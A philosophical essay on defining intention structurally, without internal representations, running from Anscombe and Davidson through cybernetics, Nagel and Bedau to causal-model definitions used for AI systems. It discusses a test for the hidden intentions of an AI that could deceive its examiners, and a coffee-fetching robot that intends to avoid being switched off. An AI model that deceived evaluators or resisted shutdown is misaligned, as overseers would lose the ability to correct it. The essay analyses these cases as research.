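# Defining Intention Without an Agent's Internal Representations

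## What a structural account of intention leaves out

People use the concept of intention to explain an action by its aim. Suppose a person lights a fire in a cold, dark room for the heat, knowing that it will also give light. Heat is the aim and light is a by-product. Most philosophers explain this difference by what is inside the person, such as a desire for warmth, a belief that the fire will bring it, or a plan for the evening. A smaller group of authors offers structural accounts, which define intention by how an action relates to its effects and surroundings, without mentioning internal representations. An internal representation is any state inside an agent that stands for something, such as a belief, a plan or a model of the world. A definition that omits these states could cover an ant, a person, a company and a computer program, but the worry is that the states are part of what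 explains an action.

The fire example comes from *A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024), which also gives a starker one. Smoking gives pleasure and damages the lungs. Smokers know this, but they don't smoke in order to damage their lungs. So neither causing an effect nor foreseeing it is enough to make it an aim.

### Three senses of intention

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which revived the modern study of the subject, introduces intention under three headings. Intentional action is doing something on purpose, such as striking a match. The intention with which someone acts is the aim the action serves, in this case warming the room. A future-directed intention is a commitment to act later, such as a decision on Monday to light a fire on Saturday, and it may exist before any action shows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes the field's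 main task as finding what unites the three.

Whether someone does something intentionally is a separate question from whether they act with the aim of doing it. Anscombe imagines a man who pumps water into a house, knows that the water will poison the people inside, and says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe holds that this reply falls outside the range of answers that mark an action as intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him as poisoning them intentionally, although he does not intend their harm. On either view, he does not pump with the intention of poisoning them. A test for intentional action may therefore not settle what the agent's aim is.

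Structural accounts mostly address the intention with which someone acts. This is the stated target of *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), a paper on intention in AI systems. Compagno and Zennaro share this target in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (2026), where they ask which effects explain why an agent intervened. Compagno concedes that his method cannot establish whether an event is an action, so the researcher has to decide that beforehand.

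In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026) try to distinguish intentional action from reflexes and random behaviour using only observable data. They stay largely agnostic about the content of goals and plans, so lighting a fire could score high on their measures without settling whether the agent wanted heat or light.

None of these accounts defines future-directed intention. Pandžić and colleagues come closest, with a measure of how much an agent's past actions reveal about its next one, which they offer as a stand-in for commitment over time. But that measure requires a series of actions. Donald Davidson, whose theory is discussed below, worried about "pure intending", where the person has taken no steps at all. For example, someone may intend to write a book review but not yet have opened the book. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending"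 to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) describes a related case, in which a dieter resolves to skip dessert, forgets the resolution all day, and remembers it on opening the menu. Until then, an outside observer may have nothing to measure.

A structural account might avoid this problem by adopting Michael Thompson's view, which builds on Anscombe, that someone who intends to do a thing is already in progress towards doing it. Intending would then involve some progress, however slight, which an observer might look for. But some intentions need no preparation, such as an intention to blink at three o'clock tomorrow. Others have no single action as their object. A person may intend to have a drink with dinner or a dessert, but not both, and it is hard to name the action that this person has begun.

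### Intention as a state of the agent

Davidson gave the classic representational answer in 1963. He held that an action has a primary reason, which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions with some feature and a belief that this action has that feature. Linne reports in *Intention and Reasons for Action* that, on Davidson's account, the primary reason also causes the action. In the case of the fire, the person favours actions that warm the room and believes that lighting the fire is one, and together this attitude and belief cause the person to strike the match. The person also believes that the fire will light the room, but heat is the aim because the favourable attitude towards warming the room helped cause the action and no wish for light did.

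An act is not intentional just because an intention caused it. Suppose a man intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention caused the shaking, but he did not shake intentionally. Davidson therefore needs the intention to cause the act "in the right way". Some philosophers think nobody can say what the right way is, while others hope to find an answer in forms of causal guidance outside intentional action. Davidson also challenged his opponents to explain how someone can have two reasons for an act and act on only one.

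In 1978 Davidson conceded that his first theory could not account for pure intending, and he came to treat intention as a state in its own right. Michael Bratman went further in 1987 and treated intentions as parts of plans. On his view, an intention controls conduct, resists reconsideration and prompts reasoning about means. Someone who has decided to build a fire on Saturday has to find wood, and cannot rationally also plan to spend Saturday elsewhere.

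On Bratman's theory, a person's intentions sometimes differ from those their behaviour suggests. A person may try for two outcomes, hoping to get one and knowing that they cannot get both. Bratman says this person intends only to try for each, because intending both outcomes would conflict with the belief that only one can happen. An observer who inferred intentions from behaviour would probably conclude that the person intends both outcomes.

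Both theories apply only to agents with beliefs, desires or plans, so using them requires finding out whether a given agent has these. We can ask people about theirs. Pandžić and colleagues point to a hypothesis that humans recognise each other's intentions by simulating creatures like themselves, and they doubt that this would work for agents very different from humans.

### Intention as a way of describing events

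Anscombe rejected the search for an inner ingredient that makes an action intentional. She argued that to call an action intentional is not to mention any extra feature it has at the time, but to use a form of description in which "in order to" has a place. For example, a chemist's account of burning wood and the remark that someone lit it in order to warm the room can describe the same fire. The remark presents lighting the wood as a means to warming the room, without adding a further event behind the lighting. For Anscombe, an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it.

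She also supplied the idea that structural authors use most. Someone who does P in order that Q must treat the objection "But if P, Q won't happen" as incompatible with having that intention. Compagno turns this into the counterfactual "if the agent did not want B, the agent would not do A," which still contains the word "want." He removes it only when testing, where he varies whether the room is already warm and watches whether people still light fires.

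For Anscombe, the agent's own knowledge helps to settle whether an action is intentional, so she should not be counted as a structural theorist. Her question "Why?" does not apply if the agent answers "I did not know I was doing that", and she holds that people can say what they are doing without looking to see. Compagno wants to test hypotheses about aims without asking agents what they believe they are doing, and Pandžić and colleagues propose to replace "why?" with "how?". They share Anscombe's suspicion of inner acts but not her reliance on what the agent knows.

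The other source is Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a system treats it as having beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do what serves those goals given those beliefs. Compagno follows Dennett in reserving the stance for behaviour that has no simpler explanation. McGregor and Chrisley have since worked on a formal version. As Pandžić and colleagues summarise it, an observer should ascribe beliefs and goals when doing so gives an accurate and compressed description of behaviour. On this view, intention belongs to a theorist's perspective on the system. Pandžić and colleagues instead look for a structure in the behaviour itself, although they grant that the stance might avoid some of the pitfalls of their own approach.

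### How much to leave out

Pandžić and colleagues call their account universal, structural and independent of any agent-specific representation or internal model. These labels mean different things:

- A definition is structural if it mentions only relations among actions, effects and surroundings.
- It is universal if it applies unchanged to every kind of agent.
- It is independent of internal representations if one can apply it without knowing whether the agent has any. The agent may well have them.

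An account of intention can be structural without being universal, as a checklist of one ant species' nest-building movements would be. Universality is currently the boldest of the three labels, because Pandžić and colleagues took their features from neuroscience models of intentional action and have not yet tested the resulting measures on any agent. It also conflicts with a tradition that separates what animals in general can do from what humans do intentionally. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this tradition to Plato and Aristotle.

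"Without representations" can mean several things. In the mildest sense, a definition omits only the format of the agent's beliefs. One can say that a person believes fire gives heat without specifying whether the belief is a sentence, an image or a pattern of firing neurons. Dennett's stance works like this. So can a definition like that of Ward and colleagues, in which intention depends on the agent's subjective causal model, meaning the agent's own picture of what causes what. The definition requires the content of that picture but can ignore how the agent stores it.

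A bigger omission is the agent's own world model, which is replaced by the true causal relations. Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent knows the true causal structure, so one model serves for both the world and the agent's view of it. Their agent still has a world model, since it anticipates what would happen if it did nothing, but it makes no difference because it matches the true one. This causes a problem when the agent is wrong, because they require the aim to be a real effect of the variable the agent acts on. If a person switches on a decorative electric fire that gives only light, believing that it will warm the room, heat cannot count as the aim. Compagno and Zennaro accept that the assumption would have to be dropped for complex or disputed systems.

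Pandžić and colleagues try to omit representation altogether and define everything over a probability distribution of events and actions, but their account still relies on representation a little. Their model treats events as inputs that the agent receives, and one of their measures assumes that the system's observations represent its environment. Someone also has to decide where the agent ends and the environment begins, and Pandžić and colleagues say they have no answer to that problem.

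### Two claims with different costs

A structural account of intention could be making a constitutive claim or an evidential one. The constitutive claim is that intention consists in the outward relations. On this view, for heat to be the aim of lighting a fire is nothing more than for the lighting to stand in the right relation to heat. The weaker, evidential claim is that such relations are good evidence of intention, whatever intention turns out to be.

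The texts shift between the constitutive and evidential readings. Compagno writes that his counterfactual about wanting good health "effectively expresses everything there is behind the idea" of health as an aim, which sounds constitutive. A few lines later he considers someone who performs magical rites to stay healthy, and says that nobody could observe this intention because the rites have no effect. In that case the intention exists without the causal relation. Compagno could reply that the counterfactual still holds, since without the wish for health there would be no rites. But then the account depends entirely on the wish, which is exactly the kind of thing a structural account was meant to do without. The evidential reading seems to fit Pandžić and colleagues better, since they speak of an operational definition and a blueprint for detecting intention, and disclaim any general definition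 of agency "in an ontological sense".

Counterexamples are a bigger problem for the constitutive claim than for the evidential one. Compagno admits that his models could describe room temperature as the intended effect of a thermostat. A defender of the constitutive claim must either accept that thermostats have intentions or find another outward condition that excludes them. Under the evidential claim, the thermostat is a false positive, and any useful test produces some of those. If two agents had all the same outward relations but different aims, the constitutive claim would be false. The evidential claim could still hold, but outward relations would not always be enough to identify an agent's aim.

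Under the evidential claim, learning how often the evidence misleads requires identifying intentions by other means. People's reports and known plans can serve this purpose, but there is much less to check against for ants and computer programs. An evidential account may therefore be calibrated on humans and extended to everything else without a comparable check, which would weaken its claim to universality.

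### Causal models

Compagno, Compagno and Zennaro, and Ward and colleagues all state their ideas with structural causal models, a framework that owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Such a model is a set of variables with equations that say how each depends on its causes. Compagno's own fireplace model has oxygen and wood as causes of fire, and heat and light as its effects. A variant with other sources of heat and light shows more of the machinery. Let every variable be 1 for yes and 0 for no:

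Fire = Match

Heat = max(Fire, Mild)

Light = max(Fire, Day)

The room is warm if the fire burns or the weather is mild, and bright if the fire burns or it is day. Match, Mild and Day are background variables, whose values are set outside the model. A setting assigns a value to each of them. For a winter night on which someone strikes a match, the setting is Match = 1, Mild = 0, Day = 0, and the equations give Fire = 1, Heat = 1 and Light = 1. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) explains that each setting fixes exactly one value for every variable, as long as no variable depends on itself through a loop. Compagno and Zennaro also attach a probability distribution to each background variable and assume that these variables are independent.

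An intervention sets a variable from outside the model. Suppose someone wheels in an electric heater. This replaces the equation for Heat with Heat = 1, which Pearl writes as do(Heat = 1), and leaves the other equations unchanged. Fire does not change, because its equation does not contain Heat. Putting out the fire instead, do(Fire = 0), changes both heat and light on a winter night.

A counterfactual describes what would have happened in an actual case if something about it had been different. Suppose an observer finds the fire lit and the room warm, and asks whether the room would have been warm without the fire. The observer first uses the evidence to update the background variables, then sets Fire = 0 and recomputes Heat. The evidence doesn't change the probability of mild weather, since the fire would have warmed the room on any day. If one day in four is mild, the room would have been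 warm with probability 1/4. This calculation relies on Match and Mild being independent. If the person who strikes the match checks the weather first and lights fires only on cold days, the two variables are dependent and the probability falls to zero.

The model's equations for Heat and Light have the same form, so nothing in the model marks one of them as the aim. Even a complete and correct list of an action's effects doesn't show which of them the agent intended. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, calls this the "fundamental problem" of teleological inference, which means inferring the ends of behaviour from the behaviour itself.

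The obvious repair is to add a variable for the person's intention. *Final models* (2023) considers this for a heating system and objects that one can delete the new variable and still have an equally valid causal model, in which the weather affects the heating through the room temperature. Compagno and Zennaro object that if the intention depends on the temperature and the temperature on the heater, the arrows form a loop. Neither objection looks decisive against Davidson. The cause he proposes is a belief about heat, which exists before the match burns, so the arrows need not form a loop. One can also delete Fire from the model above by writing Heat = max(Match, Mild), but that would not show that there was no fire.

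Proponents of a structural account can look for the aim in how the action varies. A policy is a rule for what an agent does given what it observes, and in the model it replaces the equation for the action. "Light the fire unless the weather is mild" becomes Fire = 1 − Mild, and "Light the fire unless it is day" becomes Fire = 1 − Day. On a winter night, both policies light the fire, and the room is equally warm and bright under either one. On a winter morning, only the first policy lights it.

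## Purpose as persistent pursuit of an outcome

The oldest structural idea about purpose is that an outcome is a system's goal if the system reaches it from many starting points and returns to it after disturbances. For example, someone has warmth as a goal if they light a fire on cold days, plug in a heater when the wood is damp, and fetch blankets when the power fails.

### Negative feedback

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces a short essay they wrote with Arturo Rosenblueth to this work. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposes to study any object only through its inputs, which are outside events that modify the object, and its outputs, which are changes the object produces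 in its surroundings. The essay deliberately leaves out the object's internal organisation so that one method covers machines and animals.

In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". By a goal they mean a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo that steers towards its target is purposeful. A clock is not, although people build clocks for a purpose, because its movement has no final condition.

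They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, so they define teleological behaviour more narrowly as behaviour controlled by negative feedback. In negative feedback, the gap between the object's present state and the goal determines how the object acts to reduce that gap. For example, a torpedo that has drifted left of a ship turns right.

This idea also explains some failures. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, overcorrect and swing ever more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

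But not all purposeful behaviour uses feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, yet their own classification includes purposeful behaviour without it. For example, a snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement mid-strike. One could reply that the feedback works over a longer period, since a snake that misses may strike again.

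They also draw on more than outward behaviour. They say that the concept of purpose rests on our awareness of voluntary activity, and that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. When we decide to drink, we select the purpose and the muscles follow. At least for humans, then, they seem to treat feedback more as evidence of purpose than as what purpose consists in.

### Plasticity, persistence and independence

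Later philosophers mostly replaced the feedback mechanism with the pattern of behaviour that it produces. The best-known version comes from Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), and lectures published in 1977. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, sets out Nagel's conditions and argues against them. The first two are:

- **Plasticity:** the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting positions.
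- **Persistence:** within limits, the system adjusts its behaviour when something inside or outside it threatens to prevent the goal.

Nagel's example is the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water. If an animal drinks, its kidneys remove water faster and its muscles release less. If it sweats, its kidneys remove water more slowly and its muscles release more. This behaviour is plastic because the blood returns to about 90% water from either above or below that level, and persistent because it does so despite drinking and sweating.

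A marble in a bowl also meets both conditions. It settles at the bottom wherever it is released and rolls back if pushed. Nagel accepted that nearly all processes that restore an equilibrium have plasticity and persistence. If these were enough for having a goal, he wrote, the concept of having a goal would not distinguish anything and would be superfluous.

He therefore added a third condition, following Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950). The variables that govern the system must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. The marble seems to fail this condition because its position on the slope determines the force that pulls it back.

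Nagel illustrates independence with the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates a steam engine. The arms spread as the engine speeds up, which reduces the steam supply. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The machine's design links the speed to the spread, whereas a law of nature links the marble's position to the force on it.

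### The Intentional Agency Experiment

Nagel's conditions concern what a system would do under many disturbances. Gietelink Oldenziel (2018), in *The Intentional Agency Experiment*, describes a procedure for finding out. He posted it on 10 July 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. He wants a way to discern the intentions of a highly intelligent agent that may be hiding them, and he proposes that intention is "a certain constellation of counterfactuals". The experiment tests whether an agent has a particular goal G:

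1. The experimenter takes a causal model of the world and lists the agent's possible actions.
2. The best action is the one with the highest P(G | do(a)), the probability of the goal if the agent does a. If the agent chooses a different action, it does not have the goal, and the test ends.
3. If the agent chooses the best action, the experimenter tells it that this action will not bring about G and lets it choose again.
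4. If the agent now picks the best of the remaining actions, the experimenter says that this one will fail too, and so on.

The agent earns a higher degree of agency with each round it passes.

This procedure can separate an aim from a by-product. Suppose lighting a fire is a person's best way to get both heat and light. If we tell them the fire will give no heat, they use the electric heater instead, but if we tell them it will give no light, they still light the fire. They therefore pass the second round for heat but not for light, which identifies heat as the aim and light as a by-product.

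Gietelink Oldenziel suggests approximating the test for an ant by blocking its route to sugar and seeing whether it tries another. Suppose the ant has four options: a straight path with a 90% chance of reaching the sugar, a path round a stone with 70%, a climb over a twig with 40%, and a return to the nest with no chance. The ant takes the straight path. We block that path, and the ant goes round the stone. We block that route too, and the ant climbs the twig. An ant that chose at random among the open options would pass all three rounds with probability 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/24. An ant that could only follow the straight path would pass the first round and fail the second.

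Blocking an agent's path is not quite the same as telling it that the path will fail. Gietelink Oldenziel says that if the ant climbs over our barrier, we should conclude that the barrier was a poor substitute for the information, not that the ant chose a different action. In the ideal version, the agent considers a world in which it acts and an omnipotent being prevents the goal at the last moment. He grants that we can't ask an ant to consider this, and that only a human or a sophisticated robot could. The ideal experiment therefore seems to require an agent that can represent a hypothetical situation, so only the rough version, with barriers, avoids relying on internal representations.

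The number of rounds is also an odd measure of intention. A prisoner with only one way to call for help can pass only one round, however determined he is. An agent with false beliefs about the routes may fail the first round even though it has the goal. Gietelink Oldenziel would allow choices that are close to the best and give the agent time to think. He accepts that the model fails for an agent that knows about the test and tries to deceive the experimenter.

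The commenter gworley objected that an agent's failure to choose the best action shows nothing about its goals unless we assume something about how the agent decides. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that his model stipulates the connection between goals and actions, and that applying any model to the real world takes further assumptions. This defends the experiment as a definition, but an observer who wants to use it as evidence still needs an assumption about how the agent decides.

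### Missing goals and multiple goals

In *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), Israel Scheffler raised two objections to feedback and persistence accounts of purpose. One is that the object of the goal may not exist. For Rosenblueth and colleagues, a goal involves a correlation with another object, and feedback requires signals from it. But a cat may watch a hole that no mouse lives in, and then there is no mouse to reach or to send signals.

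A defender can restate the account in terms of what the system would do in hypothetical situations. The cat would pounce if a mouse appeared, just as a torpedo fired into an empty sea would turn towards a ship if there were one. Nagel's conditions already allow for this, because they concern what the system can do. However, someone must then decide which hypothetical situations count. The same cat might drink cream if a saucer appeared, but that doesn't show that it is waiting for cream.

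The reply works less well for impossible goals. Suppose someone spends years looking for the largest prime number. There isn't one, so no action in any situation would reach it. An observer could see the person calculating persistently, but would probably need to know what the person has in mind to say what the calculation is for.

Scheffler's other objection is that several outcomes may fit the same behaviour. An ant that overcomes three barriers to reach sugar on a plate also overcomes them to reach the plate. A cat that keeps catching mice also keeps the house free of mice. Both outcomes in each pair recur from many starting points and after disturbances, so plasticity and persistence cannot be used to determine which one is the purpose.

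The natural reply to this objection is to separate the outcomes. If we move the sugar off the plate and the ant follows the sugar, the plate was not its goal. This works for outcomes that someone can separate, but the verdict then depends on which variations the observer has tried or can work out from a causal model. Some outcomes, such as catching a mouse and ending its freedom, are hard to separate even in principle.

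Bedau thinks suitably modified versions of this approach can handle many criticisms. But he considers one criticism fatal, that these versions attribute goals to systems that have none.

### Thermostats, rocks and marbles

Over-attribution means counting a system as intending when it does not. The standard examples are a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees, a rock that falls to the ground, and a marble that settles in a bowl. Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the rock and the marble, because neither supplies the energy for its movement. But they also classify a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the energy comes from the air. Their scheme treats purposeful behaviour as a kind of active behaviour, so it implies that a bird could not soar towards its nest on purpose. The energy condition also doesn't obviously exclude a thermostat connected to a heater, a textbook case of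 negative feedback.

Bedau tests several ways of completing Nagel's third condition, some of them Nagel's own and others that a defender might try. He finds a problem with each:

| Proposed condition | Bedau's counterexample |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity |
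| At least two independent forces restore the system | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes |
| These restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles that regulate water in the blood fail |
| Disturbing forces are independent of restoring forces | Most genuinely goal-directed systems fail, because they balance the two |
| The two are independent except where the system itself balances them | A marble in a bowl passes, because breaking the bowl ends the balance |
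| The causal link between disturbance and restoration is not simple and direct | A pendulum with enough added machinery passes |

For the last condition, Bedau imagines a pendulum whose string changes length with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. This makes the causes of its motion very indirect, but it doesn't give the pendulum a goal.

He concludes that goal-directedness also requires value. A marble in a bowl has no goal because its behaviour benefits nothing. If a creature had such a marble and bowl as an organ of balance, the marble would move just as before, but it would be part of a goal-directed system because its movement would be good for the creature. So two systems with the same internal dynamics can differ in whether they serve a goal.

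A structural account that adopts Bedau's proposal needs a theory of what is good for what. The proposal also has trouble with harmful aims. Bedau concedes that a goal-directed system need not actually be of value, since someone may merely have believed or intended that it would be. This reintroduces the mental states that structural accounts leave out.

#### Requiring real alternatives

A different reply is that a system has a goal only if it could have done something else. Gietelink Oldenziel places the rock at the bottom of his scale because it has no possible actions. Vaniver, a commenter on his post, objected that the experiment doesn't establish which actions a system has, since it can't distinguish a rock that could float but rolls down a bowl from a rock that can only roll. Vaniver suggested that people settle this by looking at the system's parts, and a rock has none that would let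 it float.

Gietelink Oldenziel answered that actions exist only relative to a simplified model of the world, because in a detailed enough deterministic model, humans have no alternatives either. He would not say that a rock balanced on a mountain peak has possible actions just because it may fall either way. For him, an action is what an agent selects when someone asks it to consider a hypothetical scenario.

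Requiring alternatives excludes the rock and the marble, but whether it excludes a thermostat depends on what having alternatives means. If it only means producing different outputs for different inputs, a thermostat has two alternatives, on and off. If it means considering them, the thermostat has none, but an ant may not have any either. The stricter condition also requires something inside the agent that stands for actions it does not take.

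#### Accepting degrees

One could instead accept that thermostats have goals to a small degree. In the Intentional Agency Experiment, with warmth as the outcome being tested, a thermostat in a cold room passes the first round by turning on the heating. If someone then disconnects the boiler, it fails the second round because it only keeps signalling for heat. The ant described above gets through three rounds, and a person who has friends to ask for help might get through many more. This partly answers Nagel's worry that the concept would be superfluous, because the concept still distinguishes systems by how far they adjust.

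It is hard to say what the degrees measure. Bedau argues that having a goal differs in kind from behaving as if one had it, and his elaborate pendulums support him at least against measures of complexity. The experiment's rounds measure flexibility, which is better than complexity because added machinery doesn't raise the score unless it opens new routes to the goal. But someone can intend an outcome and have little flexibility in pursuing it, as the prisoner does. A defender of the evidential claim can accept this and treat a low score as weak evidence. A defender of the constitutive claim has to say that the prisoner intends his escape less than a free person with many routes home intends to get there.

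### Ascribing goals when this predicts better

Another approach is to take Dennett's intentional stance only where it works better than a mechanical description. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this into a calculation, starting from three of Dennett's examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why its path is a parabola, while Newtonian physics predicts the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the command, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the command" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer. AlphaGo's policy network maps Go positions to moves with a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is a very short description.

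Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when they describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by the goal it pursues. An observer starts with many possible devices and many possible goals, each with a prior weight. Let D be the probability that the devices, averaged by weight, give to the observed behaviour, and let A be the same for the agents. If the observer starts out with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule gives:

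P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

They tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is in the cell ahead, which allows about 10^14 different fixed rules. Each agent heads for one of the four balloons by the shortest route, with some chance of error. The scores below are negative logarithms of D and A, so a lower score is a better fit:

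| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

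For the magenta balloon, the gap of 6.85 means the agent description makes the path about 940 times as probable as the device description does. The blue balloon shows that an agent doesn't need to be efficient, because reaching a distant balloon at all is hard to explain by simple reactions. Both descriptions fit the random path badly, and the probability that it came from a device is 0.92.

The path along the walls is the most similar of these to the marble. An observer might say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, but Orseau and colleagues argue that this appearance of agency fades once one sees the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". Their calculation does not quite test this, because the only goals it includes are the four balloons. An observer who also included avoiding walls as a goal would get a different agent score.

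On a sixth path, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. Whether it is better described as an agent or a device depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. If agents must keep one goal throughout, the agent score is 92.14 and the device score is 64.49, so the device description is better because its score is lower. If agents may occasionally switch goals, the agent score for the same path falls to 30.30, and the agent description is better.

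The result also depends on how the observer weights each description. If the observer weights devices only by the length of their programs, one program can interpret every agent as a device. The agent description can then score better than the device description by at most a fixed margin, set by the length of that program. If the observer also penalises devices for computing time, almost everything may look like an agent, because agent descriptions aren't penalised for the time spent planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting this with a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

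Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is subjective and call their definition of agency relative. Bedau objects to a related view, that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in its outcome. Undiscovered organisms would then have no goals, and a marble would have one if someone cared where it ended up. Orseau and colleagues avoid both problems because the probability depends on how well each description predicts, whether or not anyone cares about the outcome or does the calculation. But two observers with different priors can still disagree about the same ant, and its behaviour may not show that either is wrong. This dependence on priors suits the evidential claim better than the constitutive one.

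The same calculation gives a probability for each goal, so it also measures how serious Scheffler's second objection is in a particular case. On the sixth path, the observer could soon rule out the magenta balloon, but could not tell which of the other three the triangle was heading for. After the triangle changed direction, the observer became certain that the green balloon was the target only once the triangle entered the middle corridor. Until then, more than one balloon lay in the same direction.

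## Intention as the outcome whose guarantee would change the action

In the Intentional Agency Experiment, the experimenter tells an agent that its action will fail to bring about an outcome. One can also ask what the agent would do if the outcome were going to happen anyway. A person who lights a fire for heat has no reason to light it if the room will be warm anyway, but they would still light it if the room were only going to be bright, because they would still be cold. *The Reasons that Agents Act* bases a definition of intention on this difference.

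### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) had already defined intention in a similar way in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They describe an agent by the probabilities it gives to different causal models and settings, and by a utility function, which assigns a number to each way things could turn out. They assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility (the average utility weighted by probability), so they can work out what it would do in a hypothetical case.

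The definition starts from a simple test, under which someone who acts intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. This test fails when either of two outcomes would be enough to motivate the action. Suppose Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, and gains 50 units of utility from each death. If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were about to die, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. The test therefore implies that he intends neither death.

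Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by considering what happens when several outcomes are guaranteed at once. Louis gains 100 by planting the bomb, if we ignore the risk of prison. If he doesn't plant it, he gains 50 when one death will happen anyway, which is still worse, and 100 when both will, which is just as good. The smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee removes his reason to act therefore contains both deaths, so he intends to affect both. If he gained 100 from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's, guaranteeing Rufus's death alone would be enough. The set has to be the smallest one because otherwise it could also include Sibella's death, which would give him no reason to act.

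The result also depends on which alternatives we compare the action with, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the reference set. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He values the money at 5 and impressing her at 3, and the effort of working subtracts 1. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job that pays the same but pleases his parents instead, which he values at 2, he intends only to impress his girlfriend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this is right, because he would get the money either way. They also allow the reference set to include whatever society regards as the moral choice. A person's intentions may then depend partly on social norms, which are not obviously part of the relation between an action and its effects.

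So far the definition identifies which variables an agent intends to affect, but not which values the agent intends them to have. A doctor who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the operation causes it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore say that an agent intends to bring about a value of a variable if the agent intends to affect the variable, thinks the value is possible, and expects no other possible value to be better.

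Ward and colleagues find two faults in this last step. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and gets utility when the user watches. The algorithm gets even more utility if the user falls asleep with the app running, but its recommendations don't affect whether this happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to fall asleep, because that is the best possible outcome. It also implies that the algorithm does not intend the user to watch while awake, although this is why it recommends what it does.

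Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner partly anticipated the second fault. They noted that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the top prize but does not exactly intend to, and that it may make sense to count every reasonably good outcome as hoped for. This would include watching while awake again, but it would still attribute to the algorithm a hope for something it cannot affect.

### Building the subjective definition

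Ward and colleagues first define intention for a single outcome. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

They illustrate this with Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still start the fire if something else were going to destroy the car. So he intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

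The definition concerns outcomes rather than variables, so it needs no extra step for cases like the doctor's. Suppose a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who will probably not survive the operation but would certainly die without it. Withholding surgery would be at least as good as operating if the patient were guaranteed to survive without it, but not if the patient were guaranteed to die without it. The robot therefore intends the patient's survival, however unlikely it is.

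The definition counts both means and ends as intended. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and avoid being switched off before it finishes. If someone guaranteed the result of one of these steps, the robot could skip that step. So the robot intends to avoid being switched off, even if its only goal is to fetch coffee.

Ward and colleagues' definition covers only what lawyers would call direct intent, so it excludes side effects, however certain they are. Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers the nearly certain side effects of what someone directly intends. For example, a person who blows up a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends to kill the passengers. The definition would need an addition before a court could use it in such a case.

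#### Several outcomes

Sometimes no single outcome is reason enough to act. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs her 3, so donating gives her a net value of 6 − 3 = 3. If one benefit were guaranteed, she would get 2 by keeping the money, so she would still donate. If two were guaranteed, she would get 4 by keeping the money, so she would keep it.

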